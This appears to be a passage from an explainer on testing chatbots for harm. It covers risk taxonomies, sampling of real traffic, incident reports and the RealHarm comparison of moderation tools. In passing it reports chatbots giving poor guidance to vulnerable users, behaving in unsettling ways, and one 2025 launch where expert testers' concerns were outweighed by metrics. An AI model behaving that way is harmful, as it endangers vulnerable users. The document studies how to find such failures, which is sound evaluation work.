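The December 2025 version contains more than 1,700 risks. Many of these are the same risk described differently, because the maintainers record each framework's own categories. The number of distinct harms has therefore grown by less. A Good-Turing estimate would require matching the duplicates and counting the risks that appear in only one framework. The number of entries from each framework also depends on how finely its writers divided their subject.

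MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that when the researchers built the first version, they found that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks identified across all of them. Testers who take their categories from a single respected source should therefore expect gaps that other published lists could fill. However, the 30% is a share of listed risks and doesn't measure how often the missing ones occur, so a chatbot's w_0 could be much smaller or larger.

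### Reading a random sample of traffic

Testers can look for unlisted harms by drawing real conversations at random and asking reviewers to report anything that seems harmful, whether or not it is on the list. Failure then includes any harm the reviewers would recognize. If they read 12,000 randomly chosen messages with the chatbot's answers and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of recognizable harm is 0.025%, regardless of which categories are on the list.

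That limit still allows serious but rare problems. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chatbot could fail on every such message without exceeding the 0.025% limit, and a sample of 12,000 messages has a 30% chance of containing none of them. A sample needs about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Sampling users may work better. About 0.07% of weekly users showed such signs, so reading a week of conversations from 4,300 users gives the same 95% chance. Reviewers would also see problems that build up over many messages, but they would have far more to read and would intrude further on people's privacy.

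A new model has no user traffic before release, so Williams and colleagues (2026) propose running it on a stream of real user interactions and auditing the results. This approximates real use, although people might have continued a conversation differently after seeing the new model's answers. Li, Hays and colleagues describe this work as complementary to their own.

Recognizing harm remains difficult. Mental health clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A sensitive reviewer also creates a lot of work. The model in Safety Nudges flagged about 43% of all responses, and of the warnings that users rated, they found a third unhelpful.

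Developers also have to act on what the reviewers find. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed the problem during open-ended review, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and satisfied users. It has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good, and to consider an extra testing phase for volunteers. Such a rule works best if the company adopts it before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

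### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal problems that are too rare to appear reliably in a random sample. If a chatbot does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a random sample of 12,000 has about a 1% chance of including it, but among millions of users, some will run into it and may report it. The reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many conversations went well. They also arrive only after the harm has occurred.

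In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined existing lists of harms into one taxonomy. Two researchers then used it to classify 499 incidents from two public databases, and the team revised it where it did not fit. The revised taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. Only one harm, AI-generated material flooding places meant for human work, was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission systems.

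The count of one new harm out of 41 may be too low, because researchers who start from an existing list tend to see what is already on it. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate slowly, such as the loss of critical thinking, rarely appear. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues add that sensational cases such as deepfakes are probably overreported, while companies have little reason to publicize problems they find internally.

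The magazine example also shows a limit of tests that score one answer at a time. Each story may be harmless, and a judge would be right to mark it as safe. The harm comes from the number of submissions, so adding another category of unsafe answers would not help the judge detect it.

Incident trackers also need new categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* started from ten categories from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. The taxonomy still rates individual incidents, so it leaves out diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

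There is some evidence that categories based on incidents catch failures that standard lists miss. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and collected the text of 68 harmful conversations. They derived ten hazard categories from these conversations, including misinformation, unsettling behavior and poor guidance for vulnerable people. They then tested whether existing moderation tools flagged the conversations. OpenAI's tool caught 8 of the 68, Google's Perspective caught 7, and Microsoft's Azure tools caught 33. The language model GPT-4o, given the ten categories, caught 61 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 68 corrected versions of the conversations.

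Only part of this difference is due to the categories. GPT-4o could read a whole conversation, while several of the tools judged single messages and could not check facts. The researchers also derived the categories from the same incidents they used in the test, so a good fit is unsurprising. A fairer test would use incidents reported after they fixed the list, just as certifying a new category requires fresh data.

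A list built only from incidents would have a different gap, since it would miss harms that have not happened yet. RealHarm has no category for weapons of mass destruction because its collection contains no such incident, and waiting for one before adding the category would defeat the purpose of testing. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore recommend combining incident data with lists that experts derive from principles, which can include such harms.
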